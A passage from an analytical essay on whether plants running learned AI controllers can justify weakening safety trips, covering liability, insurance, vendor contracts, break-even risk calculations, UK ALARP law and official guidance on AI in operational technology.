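| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $100,000: raises the trip | $200,000: raises the trip |
| $200 million | $200,000: raises the trip | $400,000: leaves it alone |
| $400 million | $400,000: leaves it alone | $800,000: leaves it alone |

A negligence rule works better for the middle company because the company avoids all liability if it leaves the trip setting alone, whereas under strict liability it would still pay for a rupture at the lower setting. But the negligence rule works only if the court can find out what the setting was and judge whether it was careless.

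*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) shows that a company close to bankruptcy may sometimes take more care than Shavell's model predicts, or even too much. If an accident bankrupts the company, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care effectively costs it slightly less than its price. For an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the discount is only about 0.1%, too small to matter here.

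The argument fits Bhopal better than the other two cases. Union Carbide held the plant through a subsidiary, which separated the plant from most of the parent company's wealth. Broughton notes that compensation at the rates American asbestos victims received would have exceeded the roughly $10 billion that Union Carbide was worth and insured for.

Ameren and BP could both pay, so something else must explain their decisions. At Taum Sauk, the staff did not recognise the danger, and liability can't deter a risk that nobody has noticed. The people who make a saving may also never face its consequences. A manager who cuts $150,000 from this year's budget gets the credit now, while an accident may happen years later under a different manager.

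### Do insurance and regulation close the gap?

Insurance can make a small company behave like a large one, if the law requires enough coverage and the premium depends on the company's precautions. If the invented plant had to insure the full $500 million, a fair premium would be $500,000 a year at the present trip setting and $1 million at the higher one. The extra $500,000 is more than the $300,000 gain, so even a company with few assets would keep the present setting. But if the insurer can't see the setting and charges $750,000 either way, a company that raises it keeps the full $300,000.

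The insurer therefore has to know about changes. Some American property policies include a "protective safeguards" clause that lists devices such as sprinklers and alarms. Under the standard wording, the insurer won't pay for a fire if the owner knew a listed device was impaired and didn't report it, or failed to keep it in working order. Insurers can add other devices to the list, which could in principle include a relay trip and its setting.

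A clause that lets a liability insurer refuse to pay when a company has bypassed a trip may leave neighbours it has harmed with a claim against a company that has no money. A higher premium or a right of inspection gives the company a reason to be careful without taking compensation away from the victims.

Regulators can act before an accident, and their rules don't depend on a company's wealth. Taum Sauk's federal licence already required the owner, AmerenUE, to get approval before altering the plant's gauges, and the rules required it to report safety problems. But according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, AmerenUE did not report the September overflow, the loose gauges, the raised probes or the new logic until after the collapse. Federal staff inspected the plant every year, as AmerenUE pointed out in its defence, and the design had passed every review.

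The federal settlement was meant to fix this within the company. It created the position of chief dam safety engineer, who reports to senior management, can order the plant to stop generating, and must approve changes to control systems in advance. The owner also agreed to set up a way for employees to report safety concerns directly to its officers. These measures address the failure at Taum Sauk more directly than a larger fine would have, because they give someone other than the plant's schedulers the job of deciding whether a fault is a safety matter.

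American chemical plants face a similar duty under federal workplace-safety rules, which require companies to review a change to a dangerous process, such as raising a trip setting, before making it. The rule applied at Texas City too, but the refinery let people use the trailers before finishing the review of where to put them.

A physical limit depends less on reporting. The rebuilt reservoir at Taum Sauk can release an overflow safely even if every gauge is wrong and nobody has told the regulator.

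### A vendor that shares the savings

A company that supplies a learned controller may ask for a share of the savings instead of a fixed fee. This protects the buyer, who pays little if the controller doesn't work. However, it gives the supplier, as well as the buyer, a reason to want the plant run closer to its limits, and the supplier may bear almost none of the loss from an accident.

Suppose a vendor receives 30 per cent of the invented plant's extra income, and the contract caps its liability at one year's fee. With the set point at 17.5 bar, the controller adds $500,000 a year to the plant's income, and the vendor receives $150,000 of it. Raising the trip by 0.3 bar would increase the vendor's annual fee by $90,000, to $240,000. Because its liability is capped at that fee, the extra 1-in-1,000 chance of a rupture would cost the vendor only about $240 a year on average.

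Frequent losses are easier to deal with. If the vendor raised the set point to 17.6 bar and left the trip unchanged, its share of the savings would grow by $30,000, but the extra trips would cost the owner about $14.5 million a year. The owner would notice within weeks. A contract can prevent the conflict by subtracting the cost of trips from the savings before the two companies divide them.

A rare accident will almost never occur while the parties are measuring the savings, so no payment formula based on results can price it. The contract therefore has to restrict what the vendor may change. To change a hardwired trip, the vendor would have to persuade the owner to send someone to the cabinet. The contract could also require approval for any such change from a person whose pay doesn't depend on output.

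Contracts between plants and AI vendors are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know how common these terms are. The closest public model is the energy savings performance contract that US government agencies use. A contractor pays for new equipment, guarantees a level of savings and is paid from those savings for up to 25 years. The savings must be measured and verified each year. The Department of Energy provides a standard matrix in which the parties record who is responsible for risks such as changes in operating hours, maintenance and equipment performance. A plant could add trip settings, bypasses and nuisance trips to such a matrix.

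The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will limit how far a vendor can avoid liability to people outside the contract. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective controller without proving negligence, and a liability cap in the vendor's contract with the plant doesn't affect that claim. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not damage to the plant's own reactor or lost production, so who pays for those still depends on the contract. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

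Insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI, defined as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A controller that only chooses valve positions probably falls outside that definition, but "responses" is vague enough for an insurer to argue otherwise. The exclusion is more likely to apply if a plant adds a language model to advise its operators.

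The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for any use, deployment or development of AI, which would clearly include a learned controller. Berkley wrote it for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors, so it would matter most if shareholders sued the directors for approving the controller or a plant sued the vendor for bad engineering.

Many property insurance policies treat a software fault and a cyberattack differently. One widely used clause from the Lloyd's of London market, dating from 2019, excludes most losses from computer failures but still covers a fire or explosion that follows an accidental failure, though not one caused by an attacker. Under that clause, an owner could recover the cost of a reactor that burned because a learned controller made a mistake, but not if the controller had been hacked. Hardwired protection is best at preventing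 the losses from attacks that this clause leaves uninsured, so a relay trip benefits an owner with the clause more financially than one whose insurance covers both cases.

Some insurers now sell cover for AI that performs badly. In 2025 Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's that pays for certain losses when a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Such a policy could suit a controller that needs periodic retraining. But a controller can meet its promised yield until the day it contributes to an accident, so a policy tied to yield gives the vendor no reason to keep a wider safety margin.

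## How can a plant tell whether a gain justifies weakening protection?

An owner who wants to weaken a protective device knows the gain fairly well, because it recurs every year. The loss depends on how often dangerous events happen, which nobody knows well. The owner can calculate how often such events would have to happen for the loss to equal the gain, then look for evidence that they happen less often.

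### The break-even frequency

The invented plant's learned controller has halved the standard deviation of the pressure to 0.1 bar, and the set point is 17.5 bar, half a bar below the trip. If the owner bypassed the trip, the next limit would be the relief valve. A pilot-operated valve stays tight up to about 19 bar, so the set point could rise to 18.5 bar and still be five standard deviations below that limit. The extra bar would be worth $1 million a year.

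Suppose also that a fault or an attack drives the pressure up once in 20 years, that the trip and the relief valve each fail on one demand in 100, and that a rupture costs $1 billion, including the harm to neighbours. Then:

expected loss = demands a year × chance that every device fails × cost of a rupture

| Protection | Ruptures | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trip and relief valve | One in 200,000 years | $5,000 |
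| Relief valve alone | One in 2,000 years | $500,000 |

The bypass adds $495,000 a year to the expected loss, about half of what it earns. If the owner bears only $200 million of the loss from an accident, because its assets run out or insurers and victims bear the rest, its own expected loss rises by only $99,000 a year.

On these figures the bypass pays either way, so the frequency needs checking. The gain and the loss balance when:

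break-even frequency = yearly gain / (added chance of a rupture per demand × cost of a rupture)

The bypass raises the chance of a rupture per demand from 0.0001 to 0.01, an increase of 0.0099. Counting the full $1 billion loss, the break-even frequency of dangerous events is $1 million / (0.0099 × $1 billion), or about 0.1 a year, which is once in ten years. Counting only the $200 million the owner bears, it is about once in two years. If dangerous events happen at a rate between these two, the bypass makes money for the owner but costs society more than it earns.

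This calculation slightly understates the benefit of bypassing the trip, because the plant would also save the $163,000 a year that trips from ordinary fluctuations cost it at 17.5 bar. Including that saving moves the break-even frequency for the full loss from once in ten years to once in eight and a half.

### What a clean record can prove

ENEOS's learned controller has been in routine use for more than four years. Even if it has never caused a dangerous failure, four years is a short time in which to look for rare events. If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, then:

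chance of a clean record = exp(−failures a year × years)

Statisticians usually set the upper limit on a failure rate at the rate that would produce a record without failures only 5 per cent of the time. That limit is about 3 divided by the number of years in the record, so four years without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that failures average fewer than about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. At that rate, bypassing the invented plant's trip would add $7.4 million a year to the expected loss.

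The true rate is probably much lower, but the record can't show how much lower. A controller that caused a dangerous failure once in ten years on average would have a 67 per cent chance of running for four years without one.

A plant needs 30 years without a failure to show that failures happen less often than once every ten years, and six to show that they happen less often than once every two years. The owner who bears a fifth of the loss could therefore have respectable statistics in favour of the bypass after six years. Showing that the bypass is justified when the whole loss is counted would take another 24 years without a failure.

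Companies can collect experience faster by pooling it across plants: eight plants with the same controller would gather 30 years of operation in less than four. But pooling works only if the controllers are alike and fail independently. They may not stay alike, because each one learns from its own plant's data and changes when engineers retrain it. A shared flaw could also affect all eight at once. Freeman and colleagues describe widely used technology as an attractive target for this reason. If an attacker damaged the same device at every site of an electric utility, the company might not have enough staff to replace them all.

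The other inputs are uncertain too. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which the regulator HSE wrote for inspectors of major hazards and has since withdrawn, warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An error of up to tenfold in either direction would put the added loss from the bypass between $49,500 and $4.95 million a year. If the relief valve failed on one demand in 50 instead of one in 100, the added loss would be $990,000, almost equal to the gain.

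### Attacks and the multiplication rule

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the trip and the valve gives the wrong answer if an attacker disables a programmable trip before raising the pressure.

Suppose half of the invented plant's demands are attacks, and that the attackers always manage to disable a programmable trip.

| Protection | Ruptures | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
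| Hardwired trip and relief valve | One in 200,000 years | $5,000 |
| Programmable trip and relief valve | One in about 4,000 years | $252,500 |
| Relief valve alone | One in 2,000 years | $500,000 |

A programmable trip now removes only about half of the expected loss. Adding a relay trip beside it would save $247,500 a year and repay its $150,000 cost in about seven months, if nobody can alter the relay's sensor over the network. An owner who bears a fifth of the loss would take three years to recover that cost.

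The Polish attacks that CERT Polska documented in 2026 hit protection relays and process controllers at different sites, so they aren't an example of one attack defeating both control and protection at the same plant. The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East came closer.

Neither case gives a frequency that another plant could use. To calculate one, analysts would need to know how many plants attackers had tried to enter and how many they could have entered but ignored. The frequency also depends on people's decisions, which can change much faster than the rate at which sensors wear out.

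The cost of one attack is easier to estimate. If somebody drives the pressure up, bypassing the hardwired trip raises the chance of a rupture from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the expected loss from $100,000 to $10 million. One attempt would therefore cancel about ten years' income from the bypass.

### The British test of "gross disproportion"

British law requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers usually call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court decided that a company may reject a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory.

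The courts have never said how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula either, but its specialists use rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Where workers are at risk, costs may have to reach three times the benefit. For the public, the factor is about two for low risks and ten for high ones.

In the invented plant, the safety measure is the trip, which costs $1 million a year in lost profit and prevents $495,000 a year in expected losses, a ratio of just over two. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance for nuclear inspectors from October 2025, allows lost profit to be counted as a cost. But it rules out any argument about whether the company can afford the measure, and inspectors would usually count clean-up and other harm outside the site. An owner therefore couldn't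 use the $99,000 figure to defend the bypass.

| Required ratio of cost to benefit | Bypass passes if dangerous events are rarer than | Clean years needed to show this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain break-even) | Once in 10 years | 30 |
| 2 | Once in 20 years | 59 |
| 3 | Once in 30 years | 89 |
| 10 | Once in 99 years | 297 |

With one dangerous event in 20 years, the bypass passes by 1 per cent at a factor of two and fails at a factor of three. A rupture would endanger workers as well as neighbours, so the factor of three is more relevant, and the plant should keep its trip.

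A favourable ratio would not be enough on its own, because HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis as its only argument or to undermine established good practice. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, applies the method to additional measures after the operator has shown that it follows the relevant standards. If reactors like the invented one normally have a high-pressure trip, the owner would have to offer protection that is at least as good.

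"Reverse ALARP" is the argument that a protective device can be removed because it would not be worth installing today. OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), written for the offshore oil and gas industry, has a section on avoiding it. HSE's withdrawn note describes any relaxation of controls as exceptional. Its two examples of a good reason are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk. A more profitable set point differs from both because it does not reduce the danger.

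A temporary bypass is no easier to justify, because shortening it reduces the gain along with the risk. ONR does not generally accept a short duration as a sufficient reason. One month without the trip earns the invented plant about $83,000 and adds about $41,000 to the expected loss, the same ratio as for a whole year. The real ratio could be worse, because an intruder who can see that the trip is off can choose that month to attack.

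The most serious weakness of the test is that it needs an attack frequency. A company that wants to remove a trip can assume one attack in 40 years instead of 20, which raises the ratio from two to four, and no inspector could prove the figure wrong. HSE responds by putting the burden on the company. It expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the company varies its assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes, especially if the company wants to show that a measure is not worthwhile. Under the withdrawn note, companies should also adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight if uncertainty is large or the worst case could harm many people. This works well for existing devices, because doubt favours keeping them. It helps less with buying new equipment, because almost any device can look reasonable if the attack frequency is unknown.

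The test may change. In 2011 the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law, according to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025). The taskforce led by John Fingleton wants companies to have to take only the measures that are proportionate. If that meant a ratio of one, the invented plant's bypass would pass comfortably at one dangerous event in 20 years.

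UK ministers promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and hoped to finalise the change before the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. A nuclear definition would not bind a chemical plant, but Nail expects the recommendation to matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

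### Ranking by consequence

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering avoids the frequency problem by leaving likelihood out of the ranking. The company first decides how bad an event must be to qualify, such as one that costs more than $1 million to repair. A team then lists the events an attacker could cause and scores each from 0 to 5 on several criteria. In the laboratory's example for electric utilities, these include the area affected, the length of the outage, safety, cost, and whether the company could trust its systems afterwards.

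A rupture of the hypothetical reactor would get the top score for safety and cost. The team would then ask whether an attacker with every password could cause one. The attacker would need two physical devices, the relay trip and the relief valve, to fail by chance, or only the valve if the trip had been bypassed.

The method is poorly suited to valuing the second device. A rupture gets the same score with or without the trip, because the trip changes the chance of a rupture but not the damage. A company that followed this reasoning strictly could never remove a device, and it could justify adding a third and a fourth as long as any chance of a rupture remained. Money spent on those devices would not be available for hazards such as corrosion, which can occur without an attacker.

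Defenders can reply that the company does this for only a few events, because the threshold keeps the list short. They can add that Miller and Freeman call for a cost-benefit analysis before any design change. The ranking identifies the accidents that a plant should not rely on software to prevent. The plant can then compare costs to find the cheapest physical device that will prevent them.

Both approaches would keep the invented plant's trip, unless British inspectors accepted a factor of two or less. They disagree more sharply about catastrophes that an analyst considers extremely unlikely. If the owner estimated one dangerous event in 1,000 years, the bypass would add less than $10,000 a year to the expected loss and would pass the British test even at a factor of ten. The consequence-driven method would still call for engineering out the rupture. If the estimate covers only equipment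 faults, which companies have recorded for decades, the owner has good reason to trust it. If it also covers deliberate attacks, the consequence-driven method is the safer guide, because little evidence supports the estimate.

### Official guidance on AI near safety functions

The most direct guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cybersecurity centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment, and lists bypassing safety processes among the significant risks.

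The agencies are strictest about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They advise that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can make up plausible but false information. The agencies don't rule out a learned controller that only sets valves and set points, which is a different kind of system. But they advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

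A human operator can't replace the trip in the hypothetical plant. In the worst failure, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second, so an operator would have 15 seconds after it reached 18.5 bar before the relief valve opened. Human approval is more useful for slow decisions, such as whether to accept a new set point.

CISA and its partners also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the plant switches back. If the old controller takes over at the invented plant, the fluctuations double to 0.2 bar, and a set point of 17.5 bar is then only two and a half standard deviations below the trip. The fallback therefore has to lower the set point to 17 bar as well, or the plant will soon trip. If the plant were running at 18.5 bar with the trip bypassed, the trip could not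 shut it down after a bad handover.

Another recommendation is to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in. This suits a system that only advises operators, like the one at Evonik Oxeno. A controller that adjusts valves directly needs a path back into the network, which an attacker could also use. Plants that let AI adjust equipment therefore have more reason to keep hardwired limits than plants that only use it for advice.

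Certification is another obstacle. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure, and that most international technical standards for AI are aimed at office computing. They advise owners to check whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI. This guidance is not binding, but an insurer or a court could compare a company's conduct with it.

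Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, is revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety. The consultation document (ONR, 2026) has a section on programmable safety systems, and the final version is expected in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). In its existing guidance, ONR already prefers engineered protection to procedures that people have to follow, and asks designers to prioritize passive safety features, a description that fits a relief valve well.

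### The choices in order of preference

ONR expects a company to start with the safest option, record every option it considers, and include partial measures and combinations. For the invented plant, the list might look like this. The one-off costs of the sensor, the shutdown valve and the re-rating are invented figures for work done during planned maintenance.

| Choice | Gain per year | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
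| Steadier control | $500,000 (already earned at 17.5 bar) | The controller and its upkeep |
| Better pressure sensor | $60,000 to $200,000 | $60,000 once |
| Two-of-three voting | About $47,000 in avoided trips | $8,000 or more, once |
| Faster shutdown valve | $400,000 | $240,000 once |
| Re-rating the reactor to 22 bar | $2 million | $3 million once |
| Removing the trip | $1 million | $495,000 a year in expected losses |

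Steadier control comes first because it leaves every protective device unchanged. It has running costs, since engineers have to retrain the controller and operators have to stay able to run the plant without it. Lampe and Gold recommend regular practice in manual operation. They also treat a false set point as a new kind of disturbance that engineers should design for. A learned controller that sends set points over a network is exposed to this disturbance.

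Better measurement comes next because it recovers margin that existed only to cover measurement uncertainty. The gain is at the low end of the range if the plant already combines its measurement errors statistically. The owner also has to be sure that the new sensor is as accurate as its supplier promises, as the Fort Calhoun reactor's owner discovered.

Voting comes third because it prevents false shutdowns but doesn't raise the set point. According to Lampe and Gold, comparing three readings can also reveal early that somebody has tampered with one of them.

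Re-engineering the limit, with a faster shutdown valve or a higher rating, takes more work. Lampe and Gold caution that physical safeguards are hard to apply on a large scale because engineers usually design each one for a specific situation. A refinery with hundreds of trips could not study them all this way and should start with the few that limit profit.

Removing the trip is the last choice, and its gain is smaller when compared with options that keep the trip. The better sensor and the faster valve would together allow a set point of 18.1 bar, for a gain of $600,000 a year, or $570,000 after their combined cost of $300,000 is spread over ten years. Removing the trip would therefore earn only $430,000 a year more than this option, which is less than the $495,000 it adds to the expected annual loss. Removal now breaks even at one dangerous event in 23 years instead of one in ten, so the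 assumed rate of one in 20 years is too high to justify it. The owner who bears a fifth of the loss would still come out ahead by removing the trip, gaining $430,000 a year against $99,000 in added expected loss.

Removal looks even worse if the reactor can be re-rated, because re-rating would net about $1.7 million a year with the trip and the relief valve both in place.

Removing the trip makes sense if the danger it guards against no longer exists. Suppose the owner replaces the feed pump with a smaller one that can't push the pressure above 19 bar, and engineers confirm that neither the reaction nor a fire could raise it further. No fault or attack could then bring the reactor to its pressure rating.
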